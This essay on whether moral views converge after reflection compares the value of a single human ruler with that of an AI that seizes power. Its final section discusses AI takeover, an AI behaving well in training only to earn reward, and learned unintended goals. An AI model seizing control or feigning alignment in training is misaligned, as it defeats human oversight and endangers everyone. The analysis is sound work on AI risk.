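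Sobel's answer is roughly that we want things as they really are, so better information shows us what we are really choosing. Enoch objects in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* that defenders of these theories rarely count all our actual responses, favoring some over others. Sobel's answer works well for Loeb's poisoned glass, because the thirsty person wanted water all along. It helps less with whether the ideal judge should be calm or passionate, or how much she should care about having simple principles, since neither question is about correcting a factual mistake.

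The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined these choices in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021). He had been attracted to the view that you should value whatever an idealised version of you would value. Suppose you are an altruist, and a novel with no false claims or bad logic turns most of its readers into egoists. You know it would do the same to you. You could see the novel as a kind of brainwashing that your ideal self should avoid, or as an insight that she shouldn't miss. After reading it you would call it an insight, but that doesn't settle whether you should read it.

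Carlsmith doubts that any facts could determine how much weight to give intuitions about cases against general principles, so the facts alone may not pick out the best way to reflect. People could instead reflect in whatever way they now prefer, but they may be torn about that too, or may prefer a method that locks in their mistakes. Or they could use the method that their ideal selves would choose. That is circular, like deciding how to vote by using the best voting system. A bad method could also pass this test, because someone brainwashed into a view may well approve of the brainwashing.

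Carlsmith considers several replies, including that different methods of reflection might all lead to roughly the same place, or that it might not matter much if they don't. Hardly any plausible way of reflecting would lead him to devote his life to eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake. Different ideal selves could agree about that and still disagree about whether to create happy animals or something stranger that he can't yet understand. He concludes that people eventually have to choose which of their possible selves to trust, and that this choice partly creates their values.

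Realists can resist this conclusion. If there are independent moral facts, one method of reflection is better than another when it is more likely to find them, even if nobody knows which method that is.

### Reflective equilibrium and starting points

In "Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?" (2010), Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argue that someone could follow the method of reflective equilibrium perfectly and still hold unreasonable views, because the result depends on the judgments the person starts with. For example, a person might start out sure that random killing is required. In their view, much of the important work happens before the method starts, when a person comes to have reasonable judgments about cases.

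The same dependence on starting judgments could keep two entirely reasonable people from agreeing. Suppose Nadia and Tom have to choose between two policies that affect two families, and they agree about how well off each policy would leave each family.

| Policy | Worse-off family | Better-off family | Sum | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 100 | 109 | 13 |
| Y | 36 | 64 | 100 | 14 |

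Nadia thinks a gain in well-being matters equally whoever gets it, so she adds up the families' well-being and chooses X. Tom thinks gains matter more to people who have less, so he takes the square root of each family's well-being before adding, and chooses Y. Both views are consistent, and both count a change as an improvement if it makes one family better off and neither worse off.

Taking the square root of a number raises it to the power 0.5, and Nadia's simple addition uses the power 1. There are infinitely many powers in between, and the ranking of these two policies reverses at about 0.79. Two people who gave almost the same priority to the worse off, one using 0.78 and the other 0.80, would choose different policies.

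Further argument might not resolve their disagreement. Someone could object that Nadia's view would let a badly-off person suffer so that happy people could become slightly happier, or that Tom's throws away nine units of well-being. But each may have already considered the objection to their own view and decided to accept that consequence.

They could still split the difference. If each regards the other as an equally good judge, Tom might take Nadia's higher power as evidence that he should raise his, and she might likewise lower hers. That makes sense if there is a correct power that both are trying to estimate. If the number just expresses how much each of them cares about inequality, Tom's concern gives Nadia no evidence that she is wrong. The compromise would also depend on who took part, since adding a third person at 0.2 would lower the average.

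### If there are moral facts

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue in their Forethought essay that, whether or not moral realism is true, we shouldn't expect WAM-convergence, in which most people come to hold the correct moral view and are motivated to act on it. They think more people would hold the correct view if realism is true than if it is false, but fewer would want to act on it. An independent moral truth need not match what people already want, so the correct view would probably seem weird or even alien to most of them.

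Moorhouse and MacAskill apply this to two views about motivation. *Internalists* think that sincerely believing an act is wrong always brings some motivation not to do it. If so, people who suspect morality would demand a lot of them may prefer not to find out. *Externalists* think a person could become convinced that something is wrong and not care. People could then agree about morality and ignore it. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest charity may provide examples of both, since some people avoid being told they ought to give more, and others agree that they should but still don't.

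The internalist half of the argument is a weaker objection to ideal reflection than to the reflection most people would choose to do, because someone who avoids learning the truth isn't reflecting with full information. If internalism is correct, a person who completes ideal reflection will be motivated to some degree by what she finds. That motive may still be weaker than her other desires, unless Smith is right that a fully rational person acts as she judges best.

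Smith also objects to the *de dicto* motive that Moorhouse and MacAskill look for, which is the desire to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. He thinks good people care directly about honesty or about their children, and he calls it a fetish to care about them only because doing so is right. That seems a fair complaint about a father who feeds his children purely out of duty. But the *de dicto* motive is useful in someone who expects to discover moral errors.

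A view might also seem less alien to a person who reached it step by step. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention how hard it would be to explain the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC. But if the priest had lived until today and learned about each invention as it came along, he would probably understand it. The unfamiliarity is a problem mainly for somebody asked at the start to defer to a later self he doesn't recognise. For example, a person might be told that after countless years of thought they would see no reason to favour their partner over a stranger. Most people would still buy their partner a birthday present, and Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that they would take their reflective self's advice.

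The existence of moral facts wouldn't bring people to agree either, unless something connected those facts to what people come to believe. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the arguments for the correct view might be much stronger than those for other views, or that good experiences might be good in a way that anyone who has them can recognise. If the second suggestion is right, people who tried enough kinds of experience would tend to agree about which were good. But this would do more to settle what is good for a person than whether one may kill somebody to save five others.

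### If there are no moral facts

In arguing against convergence without moral realism, Moorhouse and MacAskill focus on *subjectivism*, the view that what is good depends on a person's own attitudes. On the simplest version, one outcome is better than another if and only if you prefer it. People prefer different things, and each person especially wants not to starve himself, so the future can't match everyone's preferences.

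More sophisticated subjectivists base value on what you would prefer after idealised reflection. People might agree after such reflection if there were one correct way to idealise, but subjectivists reject objective correctness about value and have little reason to accept it about methods of reflection. If the method is also up to each person, people can differ in both their starting preferences and how they reflect on them.

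Some of these choices are part of the moral view itself. People have to decide what makes a life go well, whether anything matters apart from well-being, and how to trade one good against another. If extra amounts of some good matter less and less, they also have to choose exactly how their value declines, as Nadia and Tom did. Other choices are part of the method. People have to decide how to resolve conflicts between their own preferences, how much simplicity should count, which arguments should persuade them, and how far from their present values they are willing to go.

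Two people who would probably agree on each question can still be unlikely to agree on all of them. Suppose they would reach the same answer to each of ten independent questions with probability 0.8. They would then agree on all ten with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. With twenty questions, the chance is about 1%. Real questions aren't independent, since a person's view of well-being affects many other answers, so the true chance would be higher.

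How much this matters depends on how close two people's views must be for each to be satisfied with the other's choices. Moorhouse and MacAskill assume that only a narrow range of futures achieves most of what is possible, so a small difference about which experiences are best could leave one side with almost none of the value it hoped for. If that assumption is wrong, two people could disagree on several of the ten questions and still consider each other's preferred worlds good.

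The most natural reply is that humans share a nature. Nearly everyone dislikes pain, loves their children and resents being cheated, and reflection would start from these attitudes. Moorhouse and MacAskill answer that shared preferences are far too weak to produce convergence, which they compare to two people picking the same needle out of an astronomically large haystack. They therefore find it more plausible that either something about the world pulls all sorts of beings towards one view, or there is little convergence even among humans, than that humans would converge with one another but not with aliens or AIs.

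The comparison seems right for questions like which of countless possible pleasures is best, where evolution gave us no guidance. It's less convincing for broader questions. A shared dislike of pain could lead nearly everyone to reject Caligula's aims, whatever their method of reflection. Even this agreement may not last, because people with advanced technology could change their own natures. If one person removed his capacity for jealousy and another his capacity for boredom, they would have less in common to reason from.

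Moorhouse and MacAskill's focus on subjectivism also leaves out anti-realists who think reason alone can produce agreement. Christine Korsgaard, who follows Kant, argues that anyone who values anything must value her own humanity as the source of that value, and must then value everyone else's. If this argument worked, it would apply even to Caligula without appealing to independent moral facts. Sharon Street, who also thinks value depends on the standpoint of valuing creatures, denies that it works and accepts that a coherent Caligula would have reasons to torture people. So the hope of convergence without realism depends on an argument that is disputed among philosophers with similar views about the nature of value.

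### A walk with and without a pull

Moorhouse and MacAskill picture reflection as a walk that is at least partly random, in which people who start close together drift apart. We can compare this with a walk in which the truth pulls people towards it. Measure a person's view by its distance from the correct one along a single line. Each time she reflects, she moves a fraction *k* of the way towards the truth and also takes a random step, because of what she happened to read or whom she happened to meet:

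new position = (1 − *k*) × old position + random step.

If *k* is zero, there is no pull and the walk is purely random. The table gives the root-mean-square gap between two people who start at the correct view and reflect separately, taking random steps with a typical size of 1.

| Pull towards the truth (*k*) | Gap after 100 steps | Gap after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| none | 14 | 141 |
| 1% | 9 | 10 |
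| 10% | 3 | 3 |

Without a pull, a difference in starting points never fades, but even a weak pull nearly eliminates it over long reflection. With a 1% pull, two people who began 50 units apart have less than half a unit of that difference left after 500 steps. They then disagree hardly more than one person would with themselves after reflecting twice from the same starting point.

But the pull won't bring people to exactly the same view unless the random steps get smaller, perhaps because one more book on ethics rarely does much to change the views of someone who has already read ten thousand.

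Views can also become stable without any truth to converge on. Suppose there is no pull, but each random step is typically 1% smaller than the one before. Two people who started in the same place then settle about 10 units apart, the same gap as with the 1% pull. Each would reach a stable view through reflection, and each might feel that she had finally found the answer. To detect a pull, we would have to check whether people who started far apart were coming closer together.

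Reflection might also pull people towards more than one view. If the best arguments draw people with consequentialist leanings towards one view and people with Kantian leanings towards another, reflection would sharpen their initial disagreement. People who talk to one another may also be pulled towards each other's views. They would then agree while their shared view kept drifting, and a group that had never met them could drift towards a different one.

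We have too short a record of actual reflection to know whether it draws people's views together. Extreme views have lost support, which looks like convergence, but positions in population ethics have multiplied. The philosophers surveyed twice, eleven years apart, came no closer together on normative theory, but that may be too little time for convergence to show.

### One person reflecting twice

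If the same person reflected twice by different routes, they would start with the same values each time, so any difference in their conclusions would have to come from the route.

In population ethics, someone could reflect without error and still reach different results depending on which argument she met first. Ng proved that one can't avoid the Repugnant Conclusion while accepting both Mere Addition and Non-Antiegalitarianism. Suppose a woman meets the conclusion first and is horrified by it. She might spend years looking for a way out, give up Mere Addition, and come to think that adding people with barely worthwhile lives makes the world worse. Suppose instead that she first spends years defending the idea that adding someone who is glad to be alive can't be bad. When she later meets the conclusion, she might decide that her horror comes from failing to imagine huge numbers. Both views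 are consistent, and in either case she has heard every argument by the end.

A defender of convergence could reply that an ideal reflector would notice how the order of the arguments had affected her and correct for it. She would learn that the order mattered, but to correct for it she would need a neutral order for comparison, and there may not be one. She could also consider the arguments again from the beginning, but she would already know where they led.

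She might use AI to run the many simulated reflections that Moorhouse and MacAskill expect, and have her simulated selves vote. She would at least learn how much her views depended on the path her reflection took. If 99% of the selves condemned factory farming, she could be fairly confident that this view followed from her own values. But if 55% accepted the Repugnant Conclusion, the majority might depend on which starting books and methods she had given them. She would also have to decide whether a narrow majority should win outright, whether strong convictions should count for more, and whether the selves should bargain. The outvoted selves would have their own views about these further free parameters.

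If one person went through ideal reflection twice, she would probably reach the same answers to many questions, including those about Caligula, but she might reach different answers to the questions that still divide careful philosophers. The experiments on order effects give this guess some support, but nobody has followed a person through decades of reflection twice.

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment, made a proposal that depends on whether ideal reflection would reach one result. Under *coherent extrapolated volition*, a very powerful AI would work out what humanity would want if we knew more, thought faster and "were more the people we wished we were", and act on those wishes where they converged. The problems Yudkowsky anticipated include *spread*, the extent to which a person's extrapolated wishes are unpredictable (for example, because they depend on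 chance events during reflection), and *muddle*, the extent to which those wishes conflict with one another. The AI is supposed to act less where these are large.

That caution keeps an AI from imposing one arbitrary result on people, but it would also leave the AI with little guidance in population ethics if even one person's wishes there depended on the order in which she read things. The AI would also still need a method of extrapolation, because a man who wishes he were both more impartial and more devoted to his family may not have decided which of the two he would rather be.

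## What the evidence implies for one ruler's reflection

Yudkowsky wanted his AI to do less wherever people's extrapolated wishes diverged. A human ruler need not show the same restraint, and would eventually have to decide how people treat animals, what sorts of lives to create and how many of them. Anyone living under that ruler would want to know how likely the ruler's reflection is to lead to a view they could accept, and how much they would lose if it didn't. We can give only a rough answer, but a simple model helps show which parts of the evidence matter.

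### A ruler drawn at random from philosophers

Suppose that philosophers already hold the views they would reach at the end of reflection, and that the ruler would end up with the views of a randomly chosen philosopher. Both assumptions are false, since philosophers still change their minds and rulers are rarely philosophers, but we can adjust for this afterwards.

Suppose that the endpoint of Ines, one of the ruler's subjects, also comes from a randomly picked philosopher. The chance that she and the ruler share a theory of normative ethics is then the agreement rate, 34%. A moral realist might care more about whether the ruler is right than about whether the ruler agrees with Ines. If each theory's chance of being correct equals its share of philosophers' support, the ruler also has a 34% chance of being right.

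The ruler's decisions will depend on more than normative ethics, though. The agreement rate is 50% on well-being and 40% on eating animals. If a philosopher's answer to one question told us nothing about their answers to the others, the chance of a match on all three would be

0.34 × 0.50 × 0.40 ≈ 0.07.

Even if the most popular answer to each question is correct, the probability that a random philosopher gets all three right is only 0.38 × 0.66 × 0.54, or about 13.5%.

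A philosopher's answers are somewhat correlated, which should raise the 7%. But the figure can't exceed 34%, the chance that Ines matches the ruler on normative ethics alone. It is probably much closer to 7% than to 34%, because most correlations in the survey were weak.

Future convergence would also raise the chance of a match. Someone who began with even odds on convergence would, after accounting for philosophers' disagreement, give it a probability of 42% if convergence is slow and 17% if it is fast. If a match is certain when views converge and its chance stays at 7% when they don't, the overall chance of a match is 0.42 + 0.58 × 0.07 ≈ 46% on the slow assumption and 0.17 + 0.83 × 0.07 ≈ 23% on the fast one.

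Two other corrections lower the figure. Philosophers who choose the same label in the survey may still disagree, as when two consequentialists differ over which pleasures are best. And people outside philosophy probably differ more than philosophers do. The essay *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* includes a survey of 1,084 people in several countries. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, between 11% and 14% of respondents favoured creating a hell, if there isn't one already, where the wicked would suffer forever. These respondents also chose "forever" when asked separately how long evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserved it. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey the share was between 19% and 25%. Probably few of the philosophers in the PhilPapers Survey would have answered that way.

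### From matches to value

Now let 1 stand for what the future is worth to Ines if the ruler shares her endpoint, and 0 for a future she considers worthless, such as an empty universe. If the chance of a match is *m*, and a mismatched ruler produces a share *r* of the value she could have had, the expected value is

V = *m* + (1 − *m*)*r*.

This treats every mismatch as equally bad, and assumes for now that the ruler reflects and then does what the reflection recommends.

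| Chance of a match (*m*) | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.91 |
| 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.97 |

If *r* is 0.9, Ines has little reason to care whether moral views converge. Raising the chance of a match from 7% to 70% would take her from 0.91 to 0.97. If *r* is 0.1, the same change takes her from 0.16 to 0.73. So two people who agree about everything in the surveys could still disagree about how dangerous a single ruler would be, because they have different values for *r*.

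### How much would a mismatched ruler get right?

The case for a high *r* starts with how much people with different values already agree on. Nearly everyone wants people to be healthy and to have enough money, so a ruler with the wrong theory might still cure diseases and end poverty. In their Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill expect this agreement to break down once a technologically advanced civilisation has all the health and wealth it can use.

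They picture two people with different values who each list improvements in order of priority. Both lists begin with ending easily curable diseases, then extreme poverty, and they may match for many more items. Eventually the shared items run out. A hedonist ruler might then start designing lives for pleasure alone, and a desire theorist would regard most of the future as lost. If nearly all the value that people could create lies beyond the shared items, *r* is small no matter how many items the lists share.

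MacAskill has estimated a related quantity, the expected value of the future if humanity survives. In *What We Owe the Future* he put it at less than 1% of what it might be, and the arguments in the Forethought essay led him to raise this to between 5% and 10%. That estimate includes futures in which people with different values trade with one another, which would not happen under a single ruler. So even the 0.41 in the table, for an *m* of 0.34 and an *r* of 0.1, is far more optimistic than his estimate. Most of the difference comes from *m*, since Moorhouse and MacAskill expect even classical utilitarians to disagree about which futures are best.

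Joe Carlsmith examines the same worry in *An even deeper atheism*. He starts from Yudkowsky's claim that human value is fragile, so that a future designed without one of its components could be worth almost nothing. For example, a designer who left out our dislike of boredom might fill the universe with a single excellent experience, repeated forever. Yudkowsky used this claim to argue that an AI with slightly wrong values would be a disaster, and the usual example is an AI that turns everything into paperclips.

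Carlsmith points out that some of his friends would be happy with a future of endlessly repeated bliss, or one spent inside experience machines. If Yudkowsky is right about fragility, and these friends would still hold their views after reflection, they are "paperclippers" from his point of view. The problem also arises with less unusual views. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, while negative utilitarians want as little suffering as possible. They are often similar people who read the same blogs, yet the classical utilitarians' ideal universe is full of bliss and the negative utilitarians' might be empty.

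The underlying argument is known as extremal Goodhart, after the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. Two standards can agree closely about ordinary options but disagree when somebody searches a vast number of options for the one that scores highest on one of the standards. Carlsmith borrows the blogger Scott Alexander's comparison of moral theories to train lines in the San Francisco area. Several lines share the same track through the middle of the network, so it doesn't matter which train you take until the lines divide and run to opposite ends of the map.

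However, a hard search doesn't by itself make *r* small. Suppose the ruler can choose among a million possible futures, and the ruler's and Ines's ratings both follow a bell curve, with a correlation of 0.9. The ruler's favourite will be about 4.9 standard deviations better than average by the ruler's own standard, and on average Ines will rate it 0.9 × 4.9 ≈ 4.4 standard deviations better than average. Her own favourite would score about 4.9. If an average future counts as zero, she gets 90% of what she could have had, and she would get the same share if the ruler searched through a trillion futures.

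So *r* collapses only if one of two further things is true. The two standards might be less correlated among extreme futures than among ordinary ones, just as Alexander's train lines separate after the junction. Or nearly all the value might lie in a few rare futures that differ from one person to the next, as Moorhouse and MacAskill believe. Carlsmith says that people who rely on the argument need to explain much better when and why the correlation breaks down.

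Carlsmith also shows where the argument leads if taken to its limit. Anyone whose values differ slightly from yours would make a terrible ruler, so you could trust only yourself. But you might read a book or fall in love next year, and your values would change slightly, so you couldn't trust your future self either. Carlsmith rejects this view, and thinks rule by any of a great many people would turn out far better than paperclips. The extreme view is also a problem for anyone who hopes to rule. If the same person could reflect twice and reach different answers about population ethics, someone who thinks *r* is close to zero should fear their own reflection.

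How good a ruler's future is depends on the values of the person judging it as well as on the ruler. Suppose Ines mostly wants her family and friends to live long, free and comfortable lives, and gains little from anything beyond that. Rulers with many different moral theories could give her nearly everything she wants with a tiny fraction of the world's resources, so for her *r* could easily be 0.9. Her neighbour is a total utilitarian who thinks that twice as many happy lives are twice as good. If the ruler leaves most galaxies empty, the neighbour may get less than a millionth of what was possible. Both may be right about how well the same ruler serves their values.

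Nadia and Tom, who disagreed about how much priority to give the worse off, have a high *r* for a different reason. If Tom rules and chooses policy Y, Nadia gets a total of 100 instead of 109, or 92% of the best result by her standard. If Nadia rules, Tom gets 13 instead of 14, or 93% by his. But they had only two policies to choose from, and both were about how to treat the same two families. They would have more to lose if the ruler could also decide which families existed.

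The size of the universe could even make the outcome under a mismatched ruler better. In the discussion under the LessWrong version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one commenter argues that people who seek power often have terrible goals for what happens around them but rarely care much about other galaxies. The places the dictator sees would then be bad, but most of the universe would be pretty good. Another commenter replied that a ruler who wanted to hold power for as long as possible would have no reason to let other people live freely in distant galaxies, and would send machines to collect the matter there and store its energy. The first commenter is describing people as they are now, but the second is describing a ruler who has worked out what follows from wanting to last forever, so more reflection could make this ruler worse.

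### When a mismatch is worse than nothing

In the cases considered so far, a mismatched ruler still produces something good, but less of it. Some endpoints of reflection, however, would be worse than an empty universe. According to *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, malevolent people and fanatics differ from others with mistaken values because they may put positive value on harm. A sadist enjoys other people's suffering for its own sake, and most fanatical ideologies demonise some group of outsiders.

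Suppose that 12% of possible rulers would end up wanting eternal punishment for some of their subjects, roughly the share of British and American respondents who favoured it. Let such a ruler be worth −1 to Ines, as bad as the best future is good. If 34% of rulers match her and the other 54% are worth 0.1, the expected value falls from 0.41 to

0.34 × 1 + 0.12 × (−1) + 0.54 × 0.1 ≈ 0.27.

If extreme suffering counts three times as heavily, it falls to about 0.03. The 12% figure comes from a survey of a few questions, and many of the people who held the view might drop it once they considered what "forever" means. But according to the essay on fanaticism, some fanatics may endorse their values even after idealised reflection, as the coherent Caligula would.

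### Would a ruler reflect, and act on the result?

The calculations so far assume that the ruler reflects for as long as it takes and then acts on the conclusion. Let *c* be the chance that both happen, and *u* the value to Ines of a ruler who doesn't do both. The expected value becomes

V = *c* × [*m* + (1 − *m*)*r*] + (1 − *c*)*u*.

A ruler has to want to know what is best, reflect in a way that could change their mind, and then act on their conclusion. If each step has a two-thirds chance given the ones before, the chance of all three, *c*, is about 0.3. With *m* at 0.34 and *r* and *u* both at 0.1, V is 0.3 × 0.41 + 0.7 × 0.1, or about 0.19.

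Convergence would help little in the 70% of cases in which the ruler fails at one of the steps. Even if everyone who reflected reached the same view, so that *m* was 1, V would rise only to 0.37. Optimism about dictators therefore requires favorable evidence about their motivation as well as about philosophical convergence.

There are reasons to think that 0.3 is too high. People don't become ruler of the world at random. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, a research note for Forethought, Davidson (2025) thinks that people willing to use AI to seize control of the world are more likely to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, psychopathy and a readiness to manipulate others). *Extreme power concentration*, a guide by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, adds that power can corrupt people who start out with good intentions. Once a ruler's position is secure, they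 face no consequences if they stop serving other people's interests, and they will be tempted to stop whenever those interests become inconvenient.

Selection doesn't have to favour the worst people. 80,000 Hours allows that somebody might take power reluctantly, because others were racing to build unsafe AI and a single ruler seemed the lesser evil. Such a person might well want to reflect. The organisation doesn't find this scenario very likely, which seems reasonable, since reluctant people would have to compete with people who want power.

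A selfish ruler might still become generous after running out of selfish things to buy. Most people want some good for others, and a second yacht adds less to one's happiness than the first. If selfish wants run out and altruistic ones don't, someone with enough resources would spend nearly all of them on other people, even if they cared about others only slightly. Moorhouse and MacAskill take this argument seriously, but current giving by billionaires provides little evidence for it. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of the $800 billion that their roughly $16 trillion would earn at a 5% return. Some selfish wants may also never run out. A ruler might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want to collect galaxies as others collect stamps, or keep building shrines to themselves.

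A ruler who did want moral advice could still ask for it in a way that fixed the answer in advance. They might ask their advisers to work out what follows from environmentalism, or from one religion, without letting them question it. The ruler could honestly say they had reflected for a thousand years, but Ines would have gained little from it.

Open-ended reflection may lead somewhere the ruler doesn't like. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that most people today would find the idea of reflecting on what is good confusing, expect their views to survive reflection unchanged, or see their idealised self as an alien whose wishes they have no reason to follow. A ruler who saw it that way might stop listening. It's hard to call that unreasonable, and it isn't always bad from Ines's point of view, since she might hate the conclusion too.

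Fanatics are a special case, because their ideologies forbid doubt. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* identifies fanaticism as a major cause of eight of the ten deadliest atrocities since 1800, and lists absolute certainty about facts and morals as its first defining trait. A commenter on another copy of the essay contrasts fanatics with "pure conquerors", who want power but have no creed. Conquerors could in principle be open to reflection and bargaining, and they have no motive to make anyone suffer forever. If that is right, *c* might be small but positive for a conqueror and close to zero for a true believer, and a ruler who seems cynical may be safer than one who seems sincere.

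But the value *u* of an unreflective ruler could be higher than 0.1. Dictators often torture dissidents and censor newspapers because they are afraid of losing power. 80,000 Hours points out that a ruler certain to stay in power would lose that reason for cruelty, though spite and fanatical beliefs would remain. Davidson makes a similar point about people who behave badly mainly to get ahead, since someone who already has everything has less to gain by mistreating others. Such a ruler might let people live in great comfort, because doing so would cost almost nothing.

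The model is very sensitive to *u*. Raising *u* from 0.1 to 0.5 raises V from 0.19 to 0.47, a larger gain than if everyone's reflection converged. For people who, like Ines, mostly want to live well and be left alone, a ruler's ordinary temperament could matter more than anything the ruler might conclude about ethics. Temperament matters much less for a total utilitarian, whose hopes depend on what the ruler does with the rest of the universe.

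A government run by AI systems could also go on applying Ines's values indefinitely after her death. In the past, successors have sometimes undone what a dictator did. 80,000 Hours asks readers to imagine that the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians had become permanent policy. Both societies included thoughtful people who were confident they had the important questions right.

### One ruler or several

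Sharing power among several people improves the odds that somebody with power has the right view. Suppose each person's endpoint has a 30% chance of matching Ines's. If ten people share power and their endpoints are independent, the chance that at least one matches hers is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, compared with 30% for a single ruler.

That figure depends heavily on independence. Ten people who seized power together would probably have similar backgrounds and might all rely on the same AI advisers. If there is a 50% chance that all ten reach the same endpoint, the probability of at least one match falls to 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.97 ≈ 64%.

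The group's value to Ines also depends on what one good member can do. Suppose each of the ten controls a tenth of the world's resources and uses it as they like. On average, three of them match Ines. If she values the future in proportion to the resources that people use well, her expected value is 0.3 + 0.7*r*, the same as under one ruler. Sharing power then reduces her risk of a very bad outcome but doesn't raise her expected value. But if a tenth of the resources is enough to give her nearly everything she cares about, the group is worth at least 0.97 to her, while the single ruler is worth only 0.37 when *r* is 0.1.

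Trade can improve on both figures. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of a multi-millionaire who wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's head on it. Even with a small fraction of the world's wealth, he could collect most of the coins, because he cares about them more than their owners do. Someone who cares about the welfare of digital minds could likewise pay people who don't care either way to treat those minds well. Two groups might also find an outcome that satisfies both. If one wants blissful lives and the other wants wise ones, they could create people who are both blissful and wise.

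People with very similar views may have the least to trade. If Annie and Bob both think the universe should be devoted to worship but disagree about which god to worship, no arrangement gives each of them most of what they want. Either could make a better deal with Claudia, who cares mainly about the environment. So the surveys are a poor guide to how well a group of rulers would get on. In the surveys, two utilitarians who disagree about which pleasure is best count as agreeing, even though they might have nothing to offer each other.

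Sharing power allows threats that having a single ruler would prevent. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless he gives her what she wants. Bob loses if he gives in, and loses more if he refuses and she carries out the threat. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that even a small share of resources spent on carrying out threats could destroy most of the value of the future, if bad things matter more than good ones or take fewer resources to produce. The other nine rulers could also outvote the one Ines agrees with, and ban what she and that ruler value most.

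So the 97% matters only if the member who holds the right view keeps enough power to protect it. Carlsmith makes this point about societies in general. People have never had identical values, and we have managed to live together partly because laws, rivals and elections keep anyone from gaining unlimited power. He thinks a good future requires good people to have some real power, though they don't have to be dictators.

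Several rulers might also reflect better than one. 80,000 Hours expects that when power is spread out, at least some people will choose to reflect, and their disagreements will prompt others to do the same. A single ruler who cared about ethics might reflect more than a divided world would, but from a narrow range of experience. Moorhouse and MacAskill, writing in another context, also mention the risk of ideas so seductive that almost anyone who considers them adopts them and then refuses to look further. A single ruler who adopted such an idea would commit the whole world to it.

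Someone convinced that people's reflection won't converge may draw the more self-serving conclusion that they ought to get as much power as possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill reject this by comparing two cases. In the first, nobody else's values ever come to match yours, you hold a billionth of the world's power, and the future will be a hundred-millionth as good, by your standards, as if you held all of it. If a lifetime of ambition multiplies your power by a hundred, the future becomes a millionth as good as it could be. In the second case, people broadly converge, there is an 80% chance of survival, and a surviving future achieves a tenth of its potential. Raising the chance of survival by one part in a hundred thousand would then be worth about as much as the lifetime of ambition in the first case. They think a dedicated person can do better than that, so even someone who doubts convergence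 should mostly act as if it will happen.

### An AI in the ruler's place

An AI system might also become the single ruler by seizing power from everybody, and some of the people who work to prevent this assume that a human ruler would be much better. Non-convergence weakens that assumption. If human beings reliably reached one good endpoint, a human ruler who reflected would be worth close to 1, and almost any AI would be worse. If they don't, the human ruler might be worth 0.41 or 0.19, which makes the gap between the human and an AI smaller.

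The size of the gap depends on which kind of convergence fails. Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish three possibilities, and the table gives each made-up values for a ruler who reflects and acts on the result.

| Who converges on reflection | Human ruler | AI ruler | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| humans with each other, but not AIs | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| humans and AIs | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

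The human ruler has a large advantage only in the middle row. If all three possibilities are equally likely, the average advantage is 0.33. Moorhouse and MacAskill find the middle possibility less plausible than the other two, because they doubt that shared human preferences could make people converge. If the middle row has a probability of 10% and the others 45% each, the average advantage falls to 0.15.

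It stays positive, though, because the human does better than the AI in every row. Disagreement among philosophers can change the weights on the rows, but it isn't evidence about what an AI would value. Concluding that an AI ruler would be better requires evidence about the character of the AI or of the human.

Davidson's note, published in January 2025 and updated that May, leans towards the view that a takeover by AI would be less bad than a takeover by a human, although he calls it rough and gives no figures. He first compares an average person with an average AI system. Evolution favoured ancestors who were selfish whenever they could get away with it, and selfishness still benefits people in subtle ways. AI companies reward their systems for being kind, honest and patient, and can watch what the systems do far more closely than anyone can watch a child. He found the AI systems of the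 time much nicer than people.

But an AI that took over would not be an average one. Davidson grants that a takeover would be bad news about the AI's values, since it would mean training had gone badly wrong. It might be worse news than a human takeover would be about the human's values, because we know roughly how much human values vary and very little about how much AI values might.

 

Davidson says that whether an agent seizes power depends mainly on how much it respects the law and other people's right to refuse, and only partly on how good its aims are. Companies try to give AI systems decent aims and to make them accept human control. They could fail at control while mostly succeeding with the aims, so an AI that took over might still want people to flourish. A human who took over could be vengeful or sadistic, and no company has a reason to train an AI to be either. Davidson also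 expects a powerful AI to make fewer catastrophic mistakes than a human ruler, though a human who took its advice could avoid them too.

He sees a serious weakness in his own case. Companies increasingly train AI systems on tasks that a computer can grade, such as writing software, and this rewards them for finishing the job rather than for being kind. An AI whose deepest drives were to solve problems and use resources efficiently might fill the universe with something no human would value.

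In the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, many replies to the note point to this weakness. Several commenters think everything depends on how hard it is to give an AI the values one intends. If it is easy, an AI that took over would probably be nice, but if it is hard, its values would be close to random. One of them adds that good behaviour in training is poor evidence either way, because a clever enough AI would behave well to earn the reward, whatever it wanted. Another points out that AI systems have often learned goals their trainers never intended, such as one that was supposed to identify tumours in pictures but learned to look for measuring rulers.

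A takeover would be evidence about which of these worlds we are in. Suppose that easy and hard worlds are equally likely, that an AI takes over in 5% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones, and that an AI ruler is worth 0.6 in an easy world and 0.02 in a hard one. Then 91% of takeovers happen in hard worlds, and the average AI ruler is worth 0.09 × 0.6 + 0.91 × 0.02 ≈ 0.07, well below the 0.19 for a human ruler who probably won't reflect. If AIs instead took over in 30% of the easy worlds, perhaps because decent aims do little to stop an AI from seizing power, the average would be about 0.24 and the AI would be the better ruler. Davidson's conclusion therefore depends on takeovers by well-meaning AIs being fairly common, which is the claim his critics doubt most.

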